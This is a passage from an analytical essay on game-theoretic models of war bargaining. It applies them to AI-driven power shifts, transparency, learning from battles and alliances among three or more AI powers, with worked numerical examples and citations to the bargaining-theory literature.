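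The companies were trying to protect computer systems, not to coerce anyone, but the case shows that an important capability can exist in models that nobody outside the developers can test. It also shows that a partial disclosure can cause alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies tried to calm people.

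A strong rival has the opposite problem, because it could avoid a war by proving its strength. If the leader thinks the rival is 60% likely to be weak, it demands 0.9, and a strong rival fights and gets 0.4 on average. If the rival proved its strength, the leader would demand 0.6, which would also leave the rival with 0.4. So if the proof helps the leader adapt even slightly, the rival does better by hiding its strength and fighting. It would have more reason to reveal its strength under a bargaining rule that gave it part of what the two sides gain by avoiding war.

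### Ambiguity or alarm

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. States that can't tell what their rivals have will assume the worst, build up their own capabilities and perhaps strike before they fall behind. She compares this to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster development could be safer if it were also more transparent. She has in mind published test results and rough information on computing power, and doesn't expect states to open their models to inspection.

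The example of the safe or risky demand supports part of this argument. If the leader knew which rival it faced, it would demand 0.9 from a weak one and 0.6 from a strong one, and neither would fight. Kreps also hopes that AI systems could give governments similar forecasts of how a crisis would develop. That would bring p_L and p_R closer together in the formula for the width of the range. But two governments that gave the same model different secret data would get different answers. Kreps also acknowledges that errors could mislead officials who trusted a system too much.

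Transparency about future strength is more dangerous. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* says that shared knowledge of AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war, but that a country might become more worried as it learned more about its adversary. This could happen in the earlier model of preventive war, where, under Fearon's bargaining rule, the rival attacked if it thought there was more than about a 41% chance that the leader's probability of winning would rise to 0.66.

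| Rival's belief that the power shift is coming | Chance of war if the rival stays uncertain | Chance of war if it learns the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% |

The last column assumes that the rival's initial beliefs are accurate on average. Transparency prevents some wars if the rival is already frightened enough to attack, and causes some if it isn't, as with a government that considers superintelligence science fiction. Even complete transparency would leave the commitment problem unsolved.

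Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objects in the same collection to the speed Kreps recommends, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and the damage from doing so grows as models improve. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, and they will have little time to set up the monitoring Kreps's argument depends on.

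States also have unequal reasons to be open. Kreps calls this a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its capabilities while its rival hides them may lose an advantage. She suggests that states proceed in small, verifiable steps. The bargaining models give a reason to start with forces already in the field, where accurate information can prevent a mistaken demand without revealing much about how fast the leader's AI is improving. Sharing a forecast of that improvement is riskier unless the leader can also credibly limit how it will use its future strength.

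## What fighting reveals and how terms change during a war

Nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop, even though they could go on fighting, as Wagner (2000) notes in *Bargaining and War*. The calculations so far leave this out, because they treat war as a single gamble that settles the dispute for good. Wagner concludes that fighting is part of bargaining rather than an alternative to it. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, point out that the same kind of model could describe a union and a firm. A strike costs both of them money, and as it goes on, each side learns more about how long the other can hold out.

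### What battles and offers reveal

In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2003) models a war as a series of battles with talks in between. One side proposes a division. If the other refuses, they fight over one military objective, such as a fort, and then the side that refused makes its own proposal. Each battle brings the winner one objective closer to defeating its opponent completely, but both sides suffer losses. If both know the odds of winning a battle, they settle before the first one. If one side doesn't know the odds, it can learn about them from the battles and from how its opponent negotiates.

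Battle outcomes are hard to fake, but luck makes them unreliable evidence of a rival's strength. Suppose the leader has a 0.8 probability of winning a battle against a weak rival and 0.5 against a strong one. If the leader first considers both types equally likely, a defeat lowers its belief that the rival is weak from 50% to 29%. The leader still can't rule out that the rival is weak, because a weak rival could have won by luck.

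A refused offer can reveal much more than a battle. If the leader demands 0.9 and only a strong rival would refuse, one refusal shows that the rival is strong. However, a weak rival may bluff. In the earlier example, where all strong rivals and half of weak ones refused, a refusal lowers the leader's belief that the rival is weak only from 50% to 33%, a smaller change than losing a battle would cause.

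Slantchev argues that talks usually reveal more than battles, and that fighting stops once the two sides agree closely enough about how the war is likely to go. He calls this the principle of convergence. A shared belief that the leader has a 0.66 chance of winning is enough for a deal, even if neither side is sure who will win.

A state can also gain from fighting a war that it expects to lose. Suppose the leader is 60% sure that the rival is weak and plans to demand a 0.9 share. If a weak rival forces a battle first, it has a 20% chance of winning. A win would lower the leader's confidence that the rival is weak to about 38%, and its demand to 0.6. Fighting therefore raises the rival's average share from 0.10 to 0.16, so the battle is worth fighting if the damage to the rival is worth less than 0.06.

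The proof of the main result in Slantchev's 2003 paper contained a mistake. Slantchev (2006), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations: A Correction*, says that the paper's conclusions still hold. But in the corrected version, patient rivals of different strengths often make the same unacceptable demand, so the leader learns nothing about a rival's strength from that demand. The leader then has to learn from battles and from the rival's responses to the leader's own offers. This makes the case for talks over battles look somewhat weaker than it did in 2003.

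Two related models allow only the less informed side to make offers. In Powell's 2004 model, that side starts with a tough offer and improves it after each refusal, and every round of fighting could cause either state to collapse. In Filson and Werner's 2002 model, battles reveal the balance of power and also change it, because they use up limited resources. Filson and Werner (2007), in *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War*, call the settings in their earlier work simple, and Slantchev notes that they solved the 2002 model only for a war of at most two battles.

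Terms can change during a war even if neither side learns anything. A state that has just captured a fort can demand more because it is closer to victory. This gives armies a reason to push for gains just before an armistice.

### One battle in the running example

Suppose the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is weak. The cut-off for demanding 0.9 is 40%, as derived earlier, so the leader makes the safe demand of 0.6 and there is no war. Now suppose that the two forces clash before the leader makes its demand. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a belief on new evidence, a victory raises the leader's belief to

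(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.41

This is just above the cut-off, so the leader demands 0.9. A defeat lowers the belief to 15%, and the demand stays at 0.6.

After a single victory, the leader thus switches from a safe demand to one that a strong rival will fight over. The leader has a 59% chance of winning the clash, and if it wins, there is still a 59% chance that the rival is strong. The clash therefore raises the chance of a full war from zero to 35%.

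| Leader's belief that the rival is weak | After a victory | After a defeat | Chance of full war without a clash | Chance of full war with a clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 41% | 15% | 0% | 35% |
| 60% | 71% | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 94% | 78% | 10% | 10% |

One battle changes the leader's demand only if the leader's initial belief is between about 29% and 63%. If that belief is below the 40% cut-off, the battle can only make the demand riskier. If it is above the cut-off, the leader may ask for less after a defeat, which halves the chance of war.

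A leader needs many battles to become confident that its rival is weak. If it started at 30% and won 16 battles out of 20, the expected record against a weak rival, it would be 95% sure. One defeat cancels out almost two victories, because the leader expects to beat a weak rival and so learns more from a defeat than from a victory.

These figures apply only if each demand is final. Leventoğlu and Tarar observe that in many models war likewise follows as soon as one side refuses an offer. Suppose instead that a refusal leads to one inconclusive battle, in which each side loses 0.02, and that the leader then assumes the rival is strong and lowers its demand to 0.6. A weak rival could refuse the first demand, fight the battle and end up with 0.38, so it would never accept a first demand above 0.62. The leader would gamble on that demand only if it was at least 50% sure that the rival was weak.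 Being able to negotiate again makes a refusal much less dangerous, but it also removes most of what the leader could have gained from a weak rival.

### News that makes war more likely

In the running example, good news for the leader made war more likely. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows that bad news can do the same. In Fey's model, the leader considers every probability of winning from 0 to 1 equally likely and makes a single final demand. With war costs of 0.1 for each side, his formulas give the following results.

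| What the leader has seen | Its demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| No battle | 0.90 | 80% |
| One defeat | 0.70 | 84% |
| One victory | 0.92 | 67% |

After a defeat, the leader demands much less, but a strong rival now seems so much more likely that the smaller demand carries a greater risk of war than the first. Victory and defeat both reduce the leader's uncertainty, but only victory makes peace more likely. Fey finds that a defeat raises the risk of war whenever the two sides' combined war costs are below a quarter of the prize. Enough battles would eventually remove all the uncertainty, and with it the risk of war, but he shows that even a large number may not be enough.

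Fighting does bring peace by reducing uncertainty, as is commonly claimed, but only in the long run. To predict the effect of a single clash, an analyst has to work out how it would change the leader's demand.

### What past wars show

The most extensive test is *Learning from the Battlefield* (Weisiger 2016). Weisiger assembled data on when each participant's battle deaths occurred in every interstate war in the Correlates of War collection, a standard dataset. Wars were more likely to end in a settlement after more extensive fighting, and states were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had got worse. Short bursts of intense fighting didn't have this effect, which fits the idea that governments learn from a long record of results and give little weight to a single month of heavy casualties.

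Weisiger also found that states sometimes learn from fighting only after a change of leader. New leaders without political ties to whoever was in power at the start of the war were more likely to take office when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it. The pattern was especially strong in autocracies. A government that started a war because it trusted its AI might therefore be slow to accept evidence that the AI didn't work well.

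These findings are consistent with states learning from the fighting, but don't prove that they do. A losing state has also lost soldiers and territory, so it would have reason to concede more even if it had known the odds from the start.

Other tests have given mixed results. *Settling It on the Field*, by Ramsay, used data on individual battles in 20th-century wars and, according to Fey, found little support for the idea that information from battles ends wars. Fey also cites a 2014 study by Kaplow and Gartzke that found preliminary support for a link between less uncertainty and less conflict. He isn't surprised by the disagreement, because a test for an average effect may find nothing if some battles hasten peace and others delay it.

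### Why some wars go on for years

If missing information were the only cause of war, most wars should be short. Weisiger, in *Logics of War*, finds that leaders who go to war expecting an easy victory usually learn quickly, and with fairly few casualties, that they were wrong. Powell considers long wars a weak point of explanations based on private information, since it is hard to believe that two armies could fight for years and still not know how strong they are.

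Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, adds that long wars don't fit the models, in which the two sides constantly exchange offers that might be accepted. In real wars, months or years can pass without a serious offer. From January 1943, for example, the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, largely because they didn't believe that Hitler would keep to any deal.

Fearon's explanation combines private information with a commitment problem. A weak state that accepts a poor offer reveals that it is weak, and its stronger opponent can then demand even more. Weak states therefore refuse poor offers, as strong ones do, and the opponent can find out which kind it faces only by fighting. Fearon's main case is a government fighting rebels, but he notes that the model also fits two states if one can take territory from the other.

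For example, suppose that a weak rival would collapse after two years of war on average, while a strong one could never be beaten. Each side loses 0.1 of a year's benefits for each year it fights, and both value next year's benefits about 10% less than this year's. Fearon's formulas imply that the leader fights until its estimate of the chance that the rival is weak has fallen to 10%. If that estimate starts at 30%, a rival that survives must fight for 2.7 years, and if it starts at 60%, for 5.2 years. The leader then settles for 0.6 of the benefits, which a strong rival would have accepted before the war began.

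Wars are shorter in this model if a weak rival would collapse either very quickly or very slowly. If the collapse would be quick, the leader soon wins or concludes that the rival probably isn't weak, and if it would be slow, fighting to find out whether the rival is weak isn't worthwhile. With the numbers above, the leader would settle at once if a weak rival would take 20 years to collapse.

*Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba 2011) shows that learning can even prolong a war when power is also shifting. If fighting convinces a state that its opponent will become unacceptably strong, that state has more reason to keep fighting and may expand its aims. Such wars can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer they last. For example, a clash might show a rival that the AI leader's drones are improving faster than the rival had thought. Both sides would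 then agree about the balance of power, but the rival would have a stronger motive to fight before the balance got worse.

States can also fight when they have nothing to learn from it. In a model by Leventoğlu and Slantchev, both sides know everything relevant, but neither can trust a peace because striking first is so advantageous. Fighting makes peace possible by destroying so much that a successful first strike would no longer gain enough to justify breaking the peace. By then, the losses may exceed the value of the prize, leaving both sides worse off than when the war began.

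### When failure brings victory closer

Most of these models assume that a long run of failures should make a government more pessimistic. Friedman (2013), in *Cumulative Dynamics and Strategic Assessment*, argues that this assumption is right for a repeated process, such as playing a slot machine, but often wrong for war. Many military campaigns are cumulative, meaning each effort brings success closer even if nothing seems to happen for a long time.

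Suppose the leader attacks once a month, and every attack has the same chance of winning the war, either 50% or 5%. If the leader at first considers the two figures equally likely, it expects the war to take 11 months on average. After six failures, the lower figure is almost certainly right, and the leader should expect nearly 20 more months of war.

Now suppose that the rival will give in once it has lost all its reserve units, and that the leader destroys one a month. The leader knows only that the rival started with between one and ten units, with each number equally likely. It at first expects the war to take 5.5 months. After six months without success, at most four units can be left, so it should expect only another 2.5 months. In this case, the same six failures make the leader more optimistic.

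The optimism depends on assuming that the rival has at most ten units. If the rival is building new ones, or had 30 to begin with, the leader may keep fighting for years, believing that victory is close. Friedman thinks decision-makers often struggle to tell what kind of war they are in. American officials repeatedly overestimated their prospects in Vietnam. But in May 1953 the US National Security Council called the search for an acceptable settlement in Korea "hopeless" under existing conditions, and the armistice came two months later.

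The same ambiguity would apply to an AI-enabled campaign. If an AI system has searched a rival's network for two months and found no way in, it may have nearly finished mapping the network, or it may be facing defences it can't beat. A government couldn't tell which was true from the lack of success alone, so it would need to know what the system had learned.

### When the software changes between battles

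In Slantchev's basic model, the odds of winning a battle stay the same throughout the war. That assumption suits armies with fixed equipment better than armies that can install a new AI model overnight. A rival that had held off GPT-5.6 Sol would have learned very little about how it would fare against GPT-6 Astra, which reliably broke into a test network that Sol had never breached.

In the running example, suppose the leader wins a battle but then suspects that the rival has changed its software. If the rival has changed it, the result is no longer evidence, and the leader's belief returns to 30%. The leader must be at least 94% sure that the result still applies for its overall belief to stay above the 40% cut-off. If it is only 50% sure, its overall belief would be about 35%, and it would keep to the safe demand.

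A victory may reveal little about the rival's strength if it depended on a capability that works only once. A leader that wins by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, for example, might have beaten a strong rival almost as easily as a weak one. If its chance of winning was 90% against a strong rival and 95% against a weak one, victory raises its belief that the rival is weak from 30% to just 31%. The rival can then repair the flaw, so the victory is also a poor guide to the next battle. The rival's government may still be badly frightened, because it doesn't know how many more such flaws the leader has found.

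The war in Ukraine offers examples from less advanced technology. After both sides learned to jam radio-controlled drones, Russia began steering drones through thin fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed, and by 2025 Ukraine was using them too. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at their air bases. Much of the attack's success came from surprise, so it was poor evidence of how a second attempt would go against guards who knew what to look for.

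The war didn't end quickly, despite this rapid adaptation and each side's ample opportunity to learn about the other. One possible reason is that each new weapon gave its owner new reason to hope. Another is commitment problems, and the pattern of adaptation alone isn't enough to determine which mattered more.

Slantchev expects that innovation during a war can prolong or shorten it. A state that has become stronger may reject terms it would have accepted a month earlier, or a weak state may realise that it can no longer win concessions by holding out. A state with better AI could produce either effect. A shorter war is more likely if the rival can see the improvement and doesn't expect to match it soon.

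Battles can still reveal things that change more slowly than software, such as how many drones a state can build each month, whether its troops follow orders under fire and how much loss its government will tolerate. An analyst should therefore give more weight to a battle that tested production or endurance than to one decided by a piece of software.

### Whether a limited clash is worth the risk

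Governments sometimes consider a small clash as a way to test an opponent. The running example suggests that the leader gains very little from such a test. At a starting belief of 30%, a clash raises the leader's average result from 0.600 to 0.602, before subtracting the losses from the clash itself. With nuclear damage of 5, a chance of escalation above one in 2,500 would outweigh the gain. The rival's average result falls from 0.40 to about 0.33 because it may now face the larger demand.

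At 60%, the leader gains only 0.004 from a clash. The rival's average result rises much more, from 0.22 to about 0.26, because losing the clash would persuade the leader to demand less. All of that gain goes to a weak rival, since a strong one gets 0.40 with or without the clash. A weak rival might want a limited clash more than the leader does, if it were confident that the fighting would stay limited.

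A clash reveals the most about relative strength if it tests forces that both sides would use in a larger war, and if a weak rival would clearly do worse in it than a strong one. Both governments also have to see the same result. An exchange of secret cyberattacks doesn't meet this last condition, because the attacker may not know what damage it did and the victim may not know who was responsible. It could raise the risk of escalation without bringing the two sides' estimates closer together.

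States have safer ways than fighting to learn about military strength. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa point out that states can pay to find out their own military capabilities and readiness before a crisis. Fey mentions exercises, war games and watching other countries' wars. European governments sent observers to the American Civil War, and the air battles over Lebanon in 1982 let outsiders compare American and Soviet aircraft. A state with an AI lead could invite foreign observers to an exercise with its drones, though it would probably leave out any capability that the observers could defeat once they had seen it.

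## When there are three or more AI powers

A state that could beat its rival might still lose to that rival and an ally. The leader's odds of winning, and the terms it can get, therefore depend on who else would fight.

Suppose the leader has a strength of 3, and the rival and a third power have 2 each. Under the ratio form with m at 1, the leader's chance of winning is 0.60 against the rival alone (3/5) and 0.43 against both (3/7). If AI multiplies the leader's strength by 1.25, those chances rise to 0.65 and 0.48. The leader needs a multiplier of 1.33 for even odds against both, whatever the value of m, because each side then has a strength of 4.

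| Who fights | m = 1, no AI | m = 1, with AI | m = 3, no AI | m = 3, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader against rival | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Leader against rival and third power | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Leader and third power against rival | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The third power's choice of side matters more than the AI lead. With m at 1, AI adds 5 or 6 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning, whether it fights one opponent or both, but the leader loses 17 points if the third power helps the rival. With m at 3, that loss grows to 42 points, because a high m helps a leader that is stronger than its only opponent but hurts one that is weaker than its opponents combined.

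With AI, the leader passes the 0.6 threshold for a credible threat of war against the rival alone but not against both. For the leader to pass it against both, AI would have to double the leader's strength if m is 1, or multiply it by about 1.5 if m is 3.

Usually the leader can't be sure what the third power will do. The leader's threat is then credible if the leader puts the chance of intervention below 31% with m at 1, or below 64% with m at 3. A treaty between the rival and the third power doesn't remove the uncertainty. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) reports that an early study found only 27% of allies kept their commitments. Later researchers checked what each treaty required and put the figure nearer 75%. For either value of m, the leader's threat would be credible at 27% but not at 75%. Both figures may be too low for alliances in general, since attackers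 probably prefer targets whose allies look unreliable.

### Balancing, standing aside or joining the leader

A state balances when it sides with the weaker party against the stronger, and bandwagons when it joins the stronger. *In the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1999) models a third state that can balance, bandwagon, or wait while the other two fight. It finds no general tendency to balance, and states in the model often wait or bandwagon. A strong partner is more likely to win but harder to bargain with afterwards.

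The example shows how this choice depends on m. In it, all three states want the prize, AI has multiplied the leader's strength by 1.25, and winning allies divide the prize according to their odds in a fight with each other. If the third power waits, it later divides the prize with the winner in the same way. The table gives the third power's average share before war costs.

| Third power's choice | m = 1 | m = 3 |
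|---|---|---|
| Help the rival | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Stand aside | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Join the leader | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fight both | 0.26 | 0.12 |

When m is 1, the third power gains no more from an alliance than from fighting alone. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, proved a general version of this. Two of three players will ally against the other only if the contest has increasing returns, meaning that forces achieve more combined than apart. In the ratio form, this requires m to be above 1. Skaperdas also found that the weaker players tend to combine against the strongest. In the example, the third power would split a victory equally with the rival but would get much less than half from the leader. Krainin (2014), in *Multilateral War Bargaining*, describes the same trade-off, in which a stronger ally makes threats more effective but demands more of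 what the alliance gains.

The leader could offer the third power a share of the prize in return for its help. With m at 3, a promise of 29% would match what the third power expects from helping the rival, and the leader would still get 0.69 on average, compared with 0.45 from fighting both. But once the rival was beaten, the third power could secure only 0.13 by fighting the leader, so it has little reason to trust the promise. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* counts 26 war-winning coalitions since 1815, and in 12 of them at least two members later went to war with each other. It also finds that a defeated side that is still powerful can keep the winning coalition together. A third power that joins the leader might therefore want to defeat the rival without destroying it.

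Standing aside is attractive to the third power when m is 1, because the other two fight first and it then faces only the winner. Waiting is much riskier if the winner takes over the loser's forces, chip factories and data centres. In that case, with m at 3, what the third power gets from waiting would fall from 0.18 to about 0.04, giving it a strong reason to intervene early.

*Bargaining, War, and Alliances* (Wagner 2004) gives another reason to balance. In its three-state bargaining model, states that balance do so to insure against future changes in military strength that they can't control. A government that doesn't know how strong the leader's AI will be in two years has this worry. Wagner adds that balancing can make bandwagoning more likely, and that the international system can be stable without any balancing. So if no alliance forms against an AI leader, that alone doesn't show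 that a war is coming.

### Why three-way bargains are harder

Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook, whose work Bloch describes, assume that any group with more than half of all resources can take the rest. Suppose the leader has 3.75 units of resources, and a rival and a third power have 2 each. No state has more than half, but any two together do, so two of the states always have a reason to replace any division of the prize. If the leader and the rival agree to split it equally, the third power can offer the rival 60% and keep 40%. The leader can then offer the third power 50%, and so on.

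The same rivalry protects all three states, because a state facing elimination can always offer one of its attackers a better deal. That protection disappears if AI multiplies the leader's strength by more than 1.33, because the leader then has more than half of the three states' total strength and doesn't need a partner.

States can avoid war even when alliances are unstable. Krainin finds that three fully informed states always avoid war when they divide a prize once and face no future power shifts. Niou and Ordeshook assume that the larger side always wins, which exaggerates how easily a new pair of allies could impose its terms. But the leader's share may depend on which alliance forms, so a prediction of that share based only on the leader's odds of beating the rival could be badly wrong.

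War can be unavoidable if the states are setting a common policy instead of dividing something. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) shows this with a model in which the winner of a war sets the policy it prefers. Suppose three equally strong states are negotiating a limit on military AI, from 0 (a ban) to 1 (no limit), and their preferred limits are 0, 0.5 and 1. In one of Gallop's examples, war costs these states 0.125, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively.

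- The state that wants a ban would rather attack the moderate state than accept a limit above 0.375.
- The state that wants no limit would rather attack the moderate state than accept anything below 0.65.

No limit satisfies both, although any two of the three states could reach a deal if the third didn't exist. But if each extreme state would join a war that the other started against the moderate one, attacking becomes less attractive, and all three would accept any limit between 0.4 and 0.625. Gallop thinks something like this keeps the peace over Taiwan, where China tolerates moderate policies because it expects the United States to intervene.

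In Gallop's simulations, only about 1% of nearly 6.9 million combinations of strengths, preferences and costs led to war. Among real disputes, about 15% of those with more than two participants became wars, compared with 2% of those with two. Much of that difference could arise because serious disputes attract more participants.

A deal between two states can also frighten the one left out. If the rival and the third power agreed to combine their forces a year from now, the leader's chance of winning would fall from 0.87 to 0.45 with m at 3. By Powell's condition for preventive war, no peaceful deal could then stop the leader from attacking first, because the other side's gain from waiting (0.37) exceeds what the two sides would keep by avoiding war (0.2). With m at 1, the gain is only 0.13 and a deal is still possible. A smaller or slower-forming alliance is therefore less dangerous. Concessions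 can help too, as in 1990, when they included large loans that helped win Soviet acceptance of a reunified Germany in NATO.

More powers do not always mean more danger. In *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, Krainin and Wiseman (2016) model states whose strength changes partly by chance over time. In their model, if states are patient enough, war is inevitable and spreads quickly, but adding countries has no consistent effect. Less patient states find it easier to keep the peace when they are equally strong, or when something preserves existing inequality. An AI lead that everyone expects to last might therefore be safer than one that keeps changing hands.

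Negotiations may also take longer. Chiba and Johnson (2019), who studied 255 crises since the Second World War, argue that coalitions complicate bargaining and prolong crises.

### Coalition strength does not simply add up

The leader's chance against two opponents is 0.43 if each fights as hard in an alliance as it would alone. Each may fight less hard, because a state that bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit has reason to leave the fighting to its ally. Economists call this free riding.

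*A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War* (Kenkel and Ramsay, 2016) uses a version of the ratio form in which each state's contribution is its military effectiveness multiplied by its effort, and effort is costly. Suppose that the rival and the third power would split the prize, and that each chooses its effort in its own interest. If each extra unit of effort costs the same, the leader's chance of winning, before AI, is 0.75, compared with 0.60 against the rival alone, so the rival would be better off without its ally. If the cost of each extra unit rises steadily, the leader's chance is 0.60, the same as without the ally.

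These results are extreme, but they match a theoretical finding Bloch calls the paradox of alliance formation. In *Olson vs. Coase*, where three players choose their own effort, no two of them gain by allying in either of the cases it covers. States ally anyway, so the models must leave out something important. Allies can agree on troop numbers, put their forces under a joint command or punish a partner that holds back. A state that expects the leader to attack it next also has a strong reason to fight.

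Kenkel and Ramsay (2025), in *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions*, estimated a fuller model from data on how international disputes escalated and ended. They conclude that a coalition's power differs from the sum of its members' power because partners free ride and compete with each other. They also estimate how effectively each country turns resources into military strength, and find that this depends most on population and economic characteristics. According to PoliSciData's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, their simulations suggest that earlier American involvement could have changed the course of major 20th-century conflicts despite free riding by allies.

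The exact estimates aren't settled. In the 2016 version of their paper, which used 2,295 disputes, Kenkel and Ramsay found no discernible effect of states' economic or political characteristics on their ability to wage war. Disputes from those years also can't show how AI changes a country's effectiveness.

Other evidence suggests that free riding is far from universal. *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, which PoliSciData summarises, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little sign that economically small members let others pay for their defence. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, argue that allies who distrust each other commit more resources and free ride less. Coalitions won almost 54% of their engagements between 1900 and 2003, according to data on 492 major battles published in Military Strategy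 Magazine. That is a small advantage, perhaps because coalitions form mostly against strong enemies.

In the example, the leader's chance against both opponents without AI could be 0.43 if they cooperate fully and 0.60 or more if they don't. An AI multiplier of 1.25 changes the leader's chance by less than the difference between those two figures.

### Whether states balance against a far stronger power

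If other states always united against the strongest, a large AI lead would bring less leverage than the two-state model implies. Kenneth Waltz, a leading advocate of the view that states unite this way, wrote that "success leads to failure" in international politics because too much power in one place provokes opposition. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, likewise expects states to balance against a major threat and considers bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side, an especially poor choice for states able to fight.

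Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth do not expect states to balance against a power that is already far ahead. Campbell (2014), in *Revisionist Economic Prebalancers and Status Quo Bandwagoners*, describes the threshold they propose, beyond which other states stop trying to balance and begin to bandwagon. They had in mind the United States after the Soviet collapse, when no great-power alliance formed against it. Their critics can reply that American power threatened few of the other major states, so the lack of opposition is weak evidence of how they would treat a more aggressive leader.

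The running example has a threshold similar to theirs. The table compares what the third power gets from helping the rival with what it gets from standing aside when m is 3.

| AI multiplies the leader's strength by | Help the rival | Stand aside | Gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the third power's war cost is 0.05, it balances in the first three rows and gives up in the last. The nine-month lead, with a multiplier of 1.25, is close to the point where balancing is most worthwhile, so a modest lead might provoke more opposition than an overwhelming one. If the war cost is 0.1, as in the main example, helping is never quite worthwhile. Either side of the dispute can therefore be right, depending on the cost of intervention.

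States may also join a strong power for a share of its gains, a motive that has little to do with fear and gives Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) its title. Ambitious states can collude even when they have good reason to distrust each other, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did in their pact to partition their neighbours, which Wolford mentions in *The Politics of Military Coalitions*.

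*What Makes a World War?* (Ruggiero 2023) uses disputes between 1816 and 2014 to estimate a model of who starts and joins wars. As power became more unequal, countries on the stronger side became more willing to fight, which made wars larger on average. This is evidence for bandwagoning, but Ruggiero points out that balancing can be hard to see, because a state that expects others to unite against it may never start the war.

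### The other AI powers in late 2026

The United States and China are well ahead of every other country in AI, so no third power today is as strong as the example assumes. But other states control things that the two countries need, and these states can decide whom to help.

The European Union plans to build large computing centres for AI, which would give European governments and companies more capacity to run models without foreign permission. Ewerhart and Sun's model in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* gives a reason to doubt that Europe should try to win the race outright. As the contest becomes more decisive, at least two competitors bid very high and any others eventually drop out. Europe could still gain from having enough AI to defend itself, and British and French nuclear weapons limit what an AI leader could threaten to do to those countries.

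Suppliers of chips and equipment have a different kind of bargaining power. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models bargaining over trade cut-offs in general. In its model, the target concedes half the difference between the political pressure the cut-off creates in the target country and the pressure the coercer faces. If those pressures are worth 0.3 and 0.1, the supplier gains 0.1. If a stockpile halves the target's pressure, the supplier gains only 0.025. Public resistance to giving in would also reduce the concession.

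That gain doesn't depend on the odds of war, so it isn't leverage in the narrow sense, but it could offset the leader's leverage. A chip cut-off works slowly, because existing data centres keep running. A supplier may also be too vulnerable to use its position freely. Taiwan, for example, depends on American protection from China. Ruggiero's estimates for the years after the Cold War suggest that China grew gradually less willing to attack Taiwan as American intervention became more likely and Russian help less likely.

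Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by about four months, give many more countries access to advanced AI. If the rival and the third power could start equipping their forces with them after four months instead of nine, the leader's peak multiplier would fall from 1.25 to 1.11. Its chance against both would fall from 0.48 to 0.45 when m is 1, and from 0.45 to 0.37 when m is 3. A developer can stop releasing new models but can't take back those that others have downloaded. Countries without enough chips or trained troops would gain much less from open-weight models.

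Some people propose that middle powers pool their resources so that they don't have to choose between Washington and Beijing. Such a coalition may not change the terms much until most of its members have joined. Suppose the third power is replaced by five smaller states of strength 0.4 each, which join the rival one at a time. With m at 3, the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.87 to 0.79, 0.71, 0.62, 0.53 and 0.45. Its threat of war stays credible until the fourth state joins, so each state has reason to wait for the others. With m at 1, two states would be enough to end the threat's credibility. The calculation covers only a military coalition. A group that bought computing power together could be useful to its members long before it could deter anyone.

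### Allies who share the leader's AI and states that fear it

Countries that use American AI don't necessarily add to American leverage. A close ally may fight beside the United States, but another customer may want the technology so that it can resist American pressure later.

Sharing AI with a third power is risky for the leader. If sharing gives that state the same 1.25 multiplier and m is 3, the two allies' joint chance of beating the rival rises only from 0.960 to 0.968. If the third power instead used the AI to help the rival, the leader's chance would fall from 0.45 to 0.37. On these figures alone, sharing makes sense only if the leader puts the risk of betrayal below about 9%, or 35% if m is 1. The leader can reduce that risk by letting the ally use models on servers the leader controls instead of giving it the weights. The ally then has a reason to develop an alternative, because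 the leader could cut it off in a dispute.

Which power a state fears depends partly on where it is. Selden observes in *Alignment, Alliance, and American Grand Strategy* that many countries bordering Russia and China expanded their security cooperation with the United States in the early 2000s, even though American foreign policy was largely unpopular. A country like Japan may see American AI as protection against a nearer threat, while a distant country with no such threat has less reason to accept dependence on it.

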